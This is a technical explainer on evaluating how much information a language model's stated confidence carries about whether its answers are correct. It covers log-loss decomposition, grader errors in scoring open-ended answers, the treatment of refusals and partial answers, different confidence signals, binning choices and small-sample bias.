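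Suppose all the answers in bin m have the same stated confidence, c(m), as in the example. The average loss in the bin is then:

L(m) = −acc(m) log2 c(m) − (1 − acc(m)) log2(1 − c(m))

If c(m) equals acc(m), this is just the bin's entropy, H2(acc(m)). For any other c(m), the loss exceeds the entropy by the divergence between the bin's accuracy and the stated confidence:

L(m) = H2(acc(m)) + D(acc(m) ‖ c(m))

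The next step is to average over the bins, weighting each by its share of the answers. The entropies average to H(Z|B), which is the same as H(Z) − I(Z;B). Therefore:

log loss = H(Z) − I(Z;B) + Σ (n(m) / N) × D(acc(m) ‖ c(m))

The last term measures miscalibration. It is zero if the stated confidence matches the accuracy in every bin, and it grows as they move apart. For the original model in the example, the equation reads:

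1.032 = 0.943 − 0.264 + 0.353

Weather forecasters have used this kind of split since 1973, when Allan Murphy derived one for the squared error of probability forecasts. They call the three terms uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that the split works for forecasts with any finite number of outcomes and for every strictly proper score, including log loss. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect to do best only by stating the true probabilities. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, write the version for log loss in bits, with one group for each distinct forecast. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) applies the split to whether a classifier's top-ranked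 label is correct, a right-or-wrong variable like Z.

Answer-level information is therefore the resolution term of log loss, calculated for correctness. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, suggests dividing a forecast's resolution by uncertainty to get a value between 0 and 1, and compares the result to R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression explains. For log loss and correctness, this ratio equals the normalised answer-level information.

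The split also gives the 0.264 bits a practical meaning. We can compare three people who have to put a probability on each of the model's answers being right:

- One ignores the stated confidence and always says 64%. Their average loss is 0.943 bits.
- One has a record of the model's past performance and reads a stated 0.75 as 20%, 0.85 as 50% and 0.95 as 90%. Their average loss is 0.679 bits.
- One takes the stated confidence at face value. Their average loss is 1.032 bits.

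Answer-level information is the difference between the first two losses, which is how much a person could reduce their loss by learning how often answers at each confidence level are correct. A person who takes the stated confidence at face value has a higher loss than if they had ignored it, even though it contains useful information. Reversing the confidences raises the loss at face value to 1.427 bits, entirely because the miscalibration term rises from 0.353 to 0.748.

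Pohle describes a similar case, in which an imaginary forecaster knows the expected value of a quantity but always reports it with the wrong sign. The forecasts have the same resolution as those of a colleague who reports the value correctly, but their mean squared error is 5, compared with 1 for the colleague and 2 for a forecaster who always gives the long-run average.

Remapping the stated confidences can reduce miscalibration, but it cannot add information about which answers are correct. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) show in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that no remapping of a score can achieve a lower loss than its perfectly calibrated version, which has a loss of 0.679 bits in the example. They also show that a remapping that never reverses the order of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from the treatment of ties. Getting below 0.679 bits would require the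 model to better distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the remaining loss into a part that other available information could remove and a part that it could not. Suppose the 300 answers in the middle bin were 150 correct answers to sports questions and 150 incorrect answers to chemistry questions. Anyone who knew this pattern and could see the topic would have no uncertainty left about those answers, and the average uncertainty would fall by another 0.3 bits. The model's confidence did not reflect a difference that was plain from the questions. If instead nothing about the questions distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones, nobody could remove that 0.3 bits using the questions alone. The ratio is 0.28 in both cases, so it does not show how much more the model's confidence could have conveyed.

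The equation for log loss is exact only if each bin contains a single stated confidence. If a bin mixes answers at 0.91 with answers at 0.97, an evaluator has to replace both confidences with one value or give each its own bin. A single wrong answer with a stated confidence of 1 has a loss of −log2 0, which is infinite, so the average log loss is infinite too. Weijs and colleagues point out that the same thing happens to any forecast that wrongly states an outcome as certain. Answer-level information avoids this problem because the calculation of I(Z;B) counts that answer as one more error in its bin.

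### Why it appears beside accuracy, AUC and ECE

Log loss reflects both information and miscalibration, so very different models can look alike if an evaluator reports it alone. A model with the same accuracy of 64% that attached a confidence of 0.79 to every answer would have a log loss of 1.03 bits, about the same as the original model in the example, but its confidence would carry no information. The original model's confidence carries a good deal, and a user with a record of its past answers could correct the overconfidence.

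Reporting answer-level information separately shows that difference but leaves the gaps already described. Steyvers and colleagues therefore list the ratio in their tables next to accuracy, AUC and ECE. The AUC shows the direction of the relationship. A value below 0.5 means that higher confidence tends to go with wrong answers, and a value near 0.5 with a sizeable ratio suggests that the bins are informative but out of order. The ECE shows whether a reader can take the stated numbers roughly at face value, but it can't show direction because it measures only how far confidence is from accuracy.

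Accuracy belongs in the table because the ratio doesn't measure how good the answers are. If a grader accidentally swapped all the marks in the example, the apparent accuracy would drop to 36%, but the ratio would still be 0.28 because entropy is symmetric around 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues caution that dividing by H(Z) doesn't remove every effect of accuracy. Differences in the ratio between models are therefore hard to interpret without knowing their accuracies.

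The measures can also move in opposite directions in real models. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence on other kinds of question, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The training raised the ratio from 0.08 to 0.19 and the AUC from 0.67 to 0.73, but worsened the ECE from 0.10 to 0.18. The model's confidence became more useful for picking out its errors on these questions but less reliable as a probability.

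## Scoring open-ended answers as right or wrong

A multiple-choice answer can be checked against an answer key, but a free-form answer needs a grader to decide whether it means the same thing as the correct answer. The grader may be a string-matching rule, another language model or a person. All three make mistakes, which can change the ratio of I(Z;B) to H(Z) as much as a real difference between two models would.

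### Matching the words

Exact match gives a 1 only if the answer is the same as the reference answer or one of its listed aliases, such as "USA" for "United States". It almost never accepts a wrong answer. But if the reference for Henry I's birthplace is "Yorkshire", it rejects "Selby, in Yorkshire".

Exact match often marks correct answers wrong. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 model configurations on about 6,000 riddles that native speakers had written for 61 communities, each with one short reference answer. Native speakers graded more than half of the responses, and rules or model graders scored most of the rest. Exact match missed about 47% of the answers that were finally counted as correct. Further grading raised accuracy by 64% to 166% for every model but the smallest, so exact match had missed roughly 39% to 62% of the correct answers, depending on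 the model.

String similarity accepts answers whose spelling is close enough to the reference. Cacioli originally used exact match, with a similarity score as a fallback and a cut-off of 0.85. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two strings. This method accepts small misspellings, but also some wrong answers. "Australia" and "Austria" share seven characters out of a combined sixteen, so their similarity is 14/16, or 0.875, and either would be marked correct when the reference is the other.

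Other rules count shared words. The usual score, F1, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scored by word overlap with the reference "Yorkshire", the correct answer "Henry I was born in the county of Yorkshire" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/9, so its F1 is 0.2. If the reference is "Franklin D. Roosevelt", the wrong answer "Theodore Roosevelt" has an F1 of 0.4, so no F1 cut-off can accept the first answer and reject the second. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 in published work on model confidence, and finds that agreement with human graders depends heavily on the choice.

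Containment accepts any answer that includes an alias as an unbroken run of words. It correctly accepts the long sentence about Yorkshire, but it also accepts "Kent, Hampshire or Yorkshire" and "not Yorkshire but Kent".

### Models and people as graders

A model grader receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Steyvers and colleagues use GPT-4o as the grader and rely on an earlier comparison in which it agreed with human scoring on 97% of 336 TriviaQA questions, or all but about ten.

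Model graders handle paraphrase well. They do less well when the list of reference answers is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found this with 998 answers that five older systems had given to factual questions. Human annotators labelled 400 of the answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. The best possible value in both columns of the table is 0. The columns show average credit because some of the graders give fractions of a point.

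| Grader | Credit lost on correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Containment | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Language model giving a right-or-wrong verdict | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 |

FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own grader, accepts an answer that matches the references and otherwise checks it against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. Its advantage comes from correct answers that the dataset's reference-based labels mark as incorrect. Feng and colleagues estimate that these make up about 30% of all answers marked incorrect. The ordinary model grader did better on answers that the labels mark as correct. FactForm's lower overall error also disappeared when a different language model did the judging, so the result may not carry over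 to other set-ups.

Model graders can be too strict or too lenient. On questions about statutes, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. The wrongly rejected answers included some that were accurate but underspecified. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), on open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the grader's main error was accepting answers that people had rejected. Nguyen and colleagues found both problems in the same two model graders. Each grader rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. Yet both accepted 9% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, that people had rejected. An error rate measured on one task, or even on one model's answers, is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on another.

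Human graders also disagree with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Two human graders had a kappa of 0.74 in Feng and colleagues' study, 0.80 in Nguyen and colleagues' and 0.82 in *BLUEX v2*. In *MIRROR* (2026), five people independently labelled 600 benchmark items and all agreed on 85.5% of them. Some answers are hard to judge. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, two native speakers disagreed on 27% of the answers to which two model graders gave different verdicts, about eight times the rate for answers to which the model graders gave the same verdict.

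### Errors unrelated to confidence

If the grader in the 1,000-question example flips 10% of the marks at random, a bin with true accuracy a has an expected observed accuracy of 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Entropy of observed marks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.827 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.680 |
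| All | 0.64 | 0.612 | 0.963 |

The average entropy within the bins is now 0.805 bits, so the confidence appears to remove 0.158 bits instead of 0.264. The ratio drops from 0.28 to 0.16, although neither the answers nor the confidences have changed.

A 10% grading error rate lowers the ratio this much because wrong answers are rare at high confidence. The top bin has 450 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. Randomly flipping 10% of the grades marks 45 correct answers as wrong and 5 wrong answers as correct, so half of the 90 answers marked wrong are actually correct. Even a 3% error rate, about what the GPT-4o comparison suggests, would lower the ratio to 0.24 if the grader's errors were random.

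Errors of this kind can't increase I(Z;B), because a randomly garbled copy of the marks can't tell us more about the confidence than the true marks do. The AUC behaves similarly. Santilli and colleagues prove that random errors pull it towards 0.5 and don't favour any particular confidence signal. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for marks flipped with probability p:

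noisy AUC = (1 − 2p) × AUC + p

In the example, the formula gives 0.76 and counting the pairs gives 0.75. The values differ because the formula is exact only when half of the answers are correct.

Comparisons between models are safe only if the grader makes errors at the same rate for each. Suppose two models both have a true ratio of 0.28, but one gives short answers and the other gives long ones. If the grader rejects a random 26% of the first model's correct answers and 53% of the second's, the measured ratio is 0.13 for the first and 0.07 for the second. The second model's confidence then seems less informative only because the grader wrongly rejects more of its longer answers.

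### Errors that vary with confidence

Random grading errors push the ratio in a known direction, but errors that depend on confidence can push it up or down. The next table uses the same 1,000 questions, with a grader that wrongly rejects 100 of the 640 correct answers.

| Correct answers the grader rejects | Observed accuracy | Ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 100 at random | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
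| 40 from the low bin, 60 from the middle | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 from the high bin | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.70 |

The last three graders make the same number of errors, so their overall error rates don't distinguish them. But the grader in the third row makes the confidence look almost twice as informative as it is, because its errors make low confidence a better predictor of being marked wrong. Lenient errors can have the same effect. If the grader accepted all 50 wrong answers in the high bin and made no other mistakes, the ratio would also be 0.50.

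Answer length can cause grading errors to correlate with confidence. Some confidence signals multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers get lower values. Word-overlap F1 also tends to be lower for longer answers. A long correct answer can therefore get low confidence and be marked wrong, which makes the signal look good at detecting wrong answers. Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence signals under seven grading methods, with four models and four datasets. When they used answer length itself as a signal, it was competitive under word-overlap grading but ranked last under model graders.

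Stated confidence isn't calculated from an answer's length, but it could be linked to a model grader's verdict in other ways. Santilli and colleagues suggest that wording or writing style could affect both. They also warn against using the same model to grade the answers and produce the confidence, since its mistakes in the two tasks may coincide. It is also sensible to hide the stated confidence from the grader, which may otherwise be more lenient with a wrong answer that has a confidence of 0.95.

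Marking errors also undermine attempts to correct a model's stated confidence. Feng and colleagues used exact-match marks to fit and choose adjustments to two models' stated confidences. They then scored the results on 141 held-out answers with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and mark. The adjustments improved the score by 0.239 under exact-match marks but worsened it by 0.103 under human marks. Exact match had marked 48 of the 115 correct answers as wrong, and the adjustments had lowered the confidence in many of those. With the adjusted confidences, a user who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have lost 57 more correct answers per 100 and avoided only 8 more wrong ones. In a second set of questions, the difference was much smaller, and its 95% interval included zero.

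### Cacioli's corrected marks

In a study of four small models, Cacioli checked his original scorer, which used exact match plus string similarity, against 1,200 human judgements. The scorer had marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong. These answers typically contained a correct alias inside a longer sentence, and the models differed a lot in how wordy they were.

In the third version of his paper, from July 2026, he added containment as a further fallback. This raised agreement with human judgement from 0.76 to 0.86 but introduced 1.4% false positives. He then recalculated all his results. The table gives the TriviaQA results.

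| Model | Accuracy, old marks | Accuracy, new marks | Ratio, old marks | Ratio, new marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.427 | 0.560 | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.543 | 0.584 | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral's ratio went from the highest of the four to the third highest. It fell even more on Natural Questions, the second set of factual questions, from 0.243 to 0.085.

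After the correction, Cacioli no longer claims one of his main findings, that the less accurate a model is, the more informative its confidence is. With the old marks, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −1.00. With the new marks, it is −0.80 on TriviaQA, which is weak evidence from four models, and 0.00 on Natural Questions. He attributes much of the original relation to a scorer that penalised the wordiest model.

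Mistral's ratio was higher under the old marks than under the new ones. Rejecting correct answers at random would have lowered it, so the old scorer must have rejected them more often when the confidence signal was low, as in the third row of the previous table.

Cacioli had another 630 responses from seven models judged blind, and 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scorer still rejected were right. That rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. He warns against reading much into small differences between models in the ratio.

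### How to check a grader

One remedy, proposed by Ielanskyi and colleagues, is to calculate the AUC separately with each of several model graders and prompts, then average the results. With four graders, this roughly halved the spread of their estimates. The ratio could be averaged in the same way. Averaging would also leave less room for choosing a flattering grader. In their tests, picking the most favourable grading method put one simple signal, based on the least likely token in the answer, among the top three in 50% of cases instead of 12.5%.

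Feng and colleagues point out that averaging can't remove errors that the graders share. On Nguyen and colleagues' riddles, the two model graders shared about two thirds of their errors, so human checks are still necessary. A single overall agreement rate is not enough, as the 100 rejected answers in the example show. The evaluator needs to know how often the grader errs in each confidence bin for each model.

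Feng and colleagues reduced the number of human labels such checks need. They had people label every answer on which FactForm disagreed with any of three model graders, plus a random sample of the rest, and then weighted the sample to represent all 998 answers. An evaluator could do the same within each confidence bin and use the human labels to correct the bin's measured accuracy before calculating the ratio.

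### Refusals

Even a perfect grader could not mark every reply right or wrong, because a reply such as "I don't know" is neither. In the example's low bin, 100 of the 160 answers counted as wrong could have been refusals.

| Treatment of the 100 refusals | Ratio | What the confidence is informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 0.28 | Whether the question got a correct answer |
| Exclude them | 0.19 | Whether an attempted answer is correct |
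| Make them a third category | 0.33 | Whether the reply is right, wrong or a refusal |

The third category gives the highest ratio partly because low confidence helps predict refusals, which a reader can already see. Excluding refusals suits a reader who wants to know whether to trust an answer, as long as the evaluator also reports how many there were. However, a model that refuses the hard questions is then tested on an easier set than a model that attempts them all.

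The confidence stated with a refusal is also ambiguous. A value of 0.95 might express high confidence that the model can't answer the question correctly. If the 100 refusals had that confidence and were counted as wrong, the ratio would be only 0.06.

How much the scoring of abstentions matters depends on how often models abstain. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, fewer than 1% of the responses graded by rules or people were admissions of not knowing, even though the prompt invited them. In Feng and colleagues' first test, 37 of 180 answers were abstentions. In their second test, the adjusted confidences were reliably worse than the originals only if abstentions counted as failures.

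The grader needs to recognise a refusal, however the evaluator chooses to score it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test with 330 cases whose correct grades were known in advance, with "no choice" as one of three possible grades. Seven model graders each got at least 96.7% right, while a rule that had to pick an answer every time got 63.3%.

### Partly correct answers

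If a question asks which county Henry I was born in, "the north of England" is true but doesn't name a county. The evaluator can count such an answer as right, count it as wrong or exclude it. Excluding it removes some of the hardest cases to judge, so the ratio covers only clear successes and failures. Nguyen and colleagues graded answers from 0 to 3, with 2 for partly correct, and counted only a 3 as correct. Of the responses graded by rules or people, about 37% got a 3 and another 6% got a 2, so counting both as correct would have raised accuracy to about 44%. The choice of rule determines whether the evaluation measures how well confidence predicts fully correct answers or answers that are at least partly correct.

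A third category keeps the distinction but raises the maximum uncertainty about the outcome to log2 3, or 1.58 bits, so the ratio is no longer comparable with one based on two outcomes. Graders may also disagree about where the category begins. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 84% of 330 answers when "incomplete" could count as "correct", and on 69% when it could not.

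An evaluator can also give fractional marks. FactForm, for instance, gives 0.6 to an answer with only some of the requested items when its retrieved facts don't settle the matter. The evaluator can then replace each bin's accuracy with its average mark. The result makes sense if a mark of 0.6 means that 60% of reasonable graders would accept the answer. But an answer with that mark still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the ratio can't reach 1 even with ideal confidence.

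### Answers with several claims

A paragraph-long answer may contain four true statements and one false one. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tests answers about the EU's AI Act, scores each answer against a list of criteria. Its strict score is the share of questions whose answers meet every criterion, and its loose score is the share of individual criteria met.

The share of claims that are right can be very different from the share of answers that are entirely right. If every answer has five claims, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, 90% of claims are right but only 59% of answers are entirely right. The entropy of correctness is then 0.47 bits per claim and 0.98 bits per answer. A ratio based on whole answers measures how well the confidence predicts a flawless answer, so an answer with one small error counts the same as one with five serious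 errors.

Scoring each claim separately avoids that, but it requires a confidence for each claim. If the model gives one confidence for the whole answer, all five claims go into the same bin, and the ratio can't show whether the model can tell which of them is false. Claims in the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,000 claims from 200 answers provide less evidence than 1,000 separate answers. Long answers can also be cut off before they reach the grader. An audit in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* found that the grader had received only the first 2,000 characters of some answers.

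### Questions with several right answers

Suppose a question asks for a moon of Jupiter and the reference list has only Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto. A grader that relies on the list will reject Himalia, which is also correct. A model that is accurate on astronomy may well state high confidence in that answer, and the "wrong" mark then falls in the high bin, where it lowers the ratio most. An evaluator can keep such questions and use a grader that checks facts, so that Z records whether the answer is true. With a fixed list, Z records whether the answer is on the list, but the model's confidence was about whether it is true. Dropping the questions avoids the problem but limits the result to questions with a single agreed answer.

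Scoring also needs a rule for replies that offer several candidates, such as "Io or Titan". Accepting any reply that includes a right answer rewards hedging and changes the meaning of Z to "at least one candidate is right". FactForm gives such replies a score of 0.25. To keep Z about a single answer, graders can mark these replies wrong or ask the model to choose one answer before it states its confidence. If the question asks for a complete list, it is best to treat each item as a separate claim.

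## The confidence signal, the bins and the number of questions

After marking the answers, an evaluator has to decide what to treat as the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used a number that the model stated. Cacioli used the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the model gives the same answer. The value of I(Z;B) for one model can vary greatly with the choice of signal, the choice of bins and the number of questions.

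### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated answers

Of the three signals, a stated number is the easiest to collect. It needs one more line in the prompt and a few more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and it works with any chatbot. It is also the only one an ordinary user is likely to see.

The second signal comes from the way a model writes. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cacioli takes the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually produced and averages their logarithms:

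confidence signal = (1/L) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer. Without the division by L, long answers would look less confident just because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81 for two tokens and 0.35 for ten, but the average log probability is the same for both.

This signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the evaluator needs access to them, and Cacioli notes that his method can't be used on commercial models that hide them. He also describes the signal as a measure of fluency, since it partly reflects how predictable the wording is. In its favour, accuracy rose steadily from the quarter of answers with the lowest signal to the quarter with the highest, for all four of his models on both sets of questions.

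The evaluator also has to decide which words to score. Suppose a model replies "Henry I was born in Yorkshire", with each word as one token, and gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the first five words and 0.4 to "Yorkshire". The geometric mean over the whole sentence is about 0.85, while the score for "Yorkshire" alone is 0.4. Kim and Kang (2026) warn in *Asking Is Not Enough* that comparisons between stated confidence and token probability depend on choices like this one, which researchers rarely make explicit.

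Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the problem of wording because the answers are compared by meaning. Steyvers and colleagues drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets the model's answers vary. For trivia, another model, GPT-4.1, grouped the answers that meant the same thing. If six of the ten fell into the largest group, the agreement was 0.6. Sampling requires no access to probabilities, but it takes about ten times as much computation, and grouping mistakes change the signal.

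| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per question | Values in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Any chatbot | A few tokens | A few round numbers |
| Averaged log-probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Nearly continuous |
| Agreement among ten samples | Any model that can answer repeatedly | About nine more answers, plus grouping | 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 |

Steyvers and colleagues calculated AUCs for both stated confidence and agreement, using GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B before any extra training. The questions came from TriviaQA, MMLU-PRO (college-level multiple choice) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

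| Questions | GPT, stated | GPT, agreement | Llama, stated | Llama, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the stated confidence belongs to a single answer and the agreement score to the most common of ten. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini's repeated answers on GSM8K contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, and its stated confidences conveyed almost none of it. A low ratio for stated confidence therefore describes only the confidence stated under one prompt, not all the information that the model's outputs could provide about its reliability.

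### Why stated numbers cluster

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Averaged over three sets of questions, each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct.

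The models favored round numbers even when told to use a scale from 0 to 73, choosing multiples of five 71% to 83% of the time. Dai and Wang also examined token probabilities in two models on the usual scale. In both, multiples of five accounted for more than 90% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens. They suggest that the models favor round numbers because these appear often in training text, which is plausible, but they did not examine that text.

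Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. All six models, and a seventh added as a check, had a higher meta-d′ on that scale than on the 0–100 scale. They also report higher M-ratios, but these add little evidence because Dai and Wang calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of correctness by confidence. Cacioli withdrew his M-ratios because he had made the same mistake. Two of Dai and Wang's three question sets were multiple-choice and the third was arithmetic, so the advantage may not carry over to open-ended answers.

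Classification tasks show the same clustering. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values on a standard set of sentences and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. With so few values, changing how the line was drawn between two points on a graph moved one method from best to worst in the ranking.

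Merdjanovska and colleagues' remedy is to average the numbers the model could have stated, weighted by their probabilities. If a model states 95 but gave 95 a probability of 0.6, 90 a probability of 0.3 and 80 a probability of 0.1, the weighted average is 92. Another answer with a stated 95 might have an average of 94, so the two no longer tie. They report that weighting of this kind improved their measure by 2.3 points without extra computation. However, it requires access to token probabilities, which removes the main advantage of a stated number.

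A model can use more distinct confidence values without giving more information. When Steyvers and colleagues added small random amounts to the confidences on which they trained GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model used 81 different values on TriviaQA, compared with 12 without the random amounts. On new questions from the three training sets, TriviaQA, MMLU-PRO and GSM8K, the AUC was 0.76 with the random amounts and 0.77 without them, so the extra values did not help separate right answers from wrong ones there. Clustering does harm when answers with clearly different chances of being right get the same value, or get different values that the evaluator puts in the same bin.

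### Fixed bins and quantile bins

Merging two bins never raises I(Z;B), because it discards information about which of the two an answer came from. It lowers I(Z;B) unless both bins have the same accuracy, in which case I(Z;B) is unchanged.

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the middle bin had 300 answers, half of them right, and the high bin had 500 answers, 90% of them right. Merging them gives one bin of 800 answers with an accuracy of 75%. I(Z;B) falls from 0.264 to 0.149 bits, and the ratio falls from 0.28 to 0.16. The AUC stays at 0.82 if the evaluator calculates it from the original confidences rather than the bins.

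Moving the bin edges can change the measured information even when the number of bins stays the same. Dayan simulated a rater with an extra clue, first using four bins with edges at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and then four bins of equal width. The change raised the information from 0.10 to 0.12 bits when the clue was very noisy and lowered it from 0.62 to 0.60 bits when the clue was precise.

Steyvers and colleagues use 11 fixed bins with the same edges for every model. The weakness of fixed bins is that most are empty when a model's confidences cluster. Both untrained models' confidences clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and these values fall in only two of the 11 bins.

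Cacioli sets the edges of his eight bins so that each holds an eighth of a model's answers on a given set of questions, or about 625 of the 5,000 on TriviaQA. Bins with equal numbers of answers suit a log-probability, which has no natural scale and rarely produces ties. He sets the edges from answers produced at a temperature of 1 and keeps them for the other temperatures he tests.

Quantile bins work badly for stated confidences. If 68% of a model's confidences are exactly 100, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, five of the seven edges between eight quantile bins fall on 100. The evaluator then has to merge those bins or split identical confidences arbitrarily between them. Choosing quantile bins over equal-width bins can also change the ECE. For the same answers and confidences from one Llama 4 model, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.115 with ten bins of equal width and 0.078 with ten bins holding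 equal numbers of answers.

When a model states only a few different confidence values, giving each value its own bin is the simplest way to avoid merging them. Values that occur only a handful of times still need to be merged with their neighbours, because small bins create a different problem.

### A puzzle in the TriviaQA results

Before the extra training, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.73 on TriviaQA, so GPT's stated confidence was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their ratios were 0.05 and 0.13, so Llama's confidence was more than twice as informative by that measure. Dividing by H(Z) doesn't explain the gap, which is nearly as large before the division. The models' accuracies were 0.49 and 0.64, so H(Z) was 1.00 bits for GPT and 0.94 bits for Llama.

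A likely explanation, though it is an inference from the published figures and not a finding, is that the fixed bins merged GPT's clustered confidences while the AUC still ranked them. These made-up counts for 1,000 answers show how that could happen:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Fixed bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 110 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.8 to just under 0.9 |
| 0.90 | 440 | 140 | 0.32 | 0.9 to just under 1 |
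| 0.95 | 450 | 335 | 0.74 | 0.9 to just under 1 |

The accuracy is 0.49, the AUC is 0.75 and the ECE is 0.43, all close to the values that Steyvers and colleagues report for GPT-4.1-mini. With one bin for each stated value, the ratio is 0.17. With the 11 fixed bins, answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 or 0.95 share a bin with an accuracy of 53%, and the ratio is 0.05.

Round numbers also cause a problem because they fall exactly on the edges of such bins. If the evaluator's software put a confidence of 0.90 in the lower bin instead of the upper one, the answers at 0.85 and 0.90 would share a bin and those at 0.95 would have their own. This would triple the ratio to 0.16, and few readers would think to ask how the software assigns values on a bin edge.

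The example shows only that merging could have produced GPT's figures. Llama's stated confidences clustered in the same range, so the explanation also requires that the fixed bins happened to preserve more of the differences in Llama's accuracy. The test sets also differed, with 559 TriviaQA questions for GPT and, according to the supplementary tables, 1,000 for Llama. Steyvers and colleagues have published the models' responses, so anyone could check whether merging explains the figures by recalculating both ratios with a separate bin for each stated confidence.

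### Why small samples make the value too high

Merging bins only loses information, but using as many bins as possible can inflate the ratio. With a continuous signal such as a log-probability, nearly every answer would get its own bin. With one answer per bin, either right or wrong, the entropy within every bin would be zero and the ratio would be 1, even if the signal were pure noise.

A milder version of the same error affects any finite sample. Suppose a model is right half the time and picks its confidence at random, so the true I(Z;B) is zero. If 559 answers fall evenly into 11 bins, each bin has about 51 answers, and its observed accuracy will typically be about 7 percentage points above or below 50%. The calculation counts these chance differences as information. Averaging over many experiments doesn't remove the error, because the estimate of I(Z;B) is never negative.

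Statisticians know how large this error is on average. When the bins are unrelated to correctness, the estimate of I(Z;B) multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of occupied bins minus 1. The average excess is therefore:

excess ≈ (occupied bins − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

For 11 occupied bins and 559 questions, this gives 10 / 775, or about 0.013 bits. For Cacioli's eight bins and 5,000 questions, it gives 0.001 bits. The approximation also works reasonably well when confidence carries information, if each bin has more than a few right and wrong answers.

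An excess of 0.013 bits is small compared with a ratio of 0.3, but it would be about a quarter of a ratio of 0.05. The excess grows quickly when an evaluator divides the questions into topics. For the 634 science and technology questions among Cacioli's 5,000, the excess is 0.008 bits, about eight times as large as for the whole set. With 100 questions and 11 occupied bins, the excess would be 0.07 bits, more than the untrained GPT-4.1-mini's ratio on TriviaQA.

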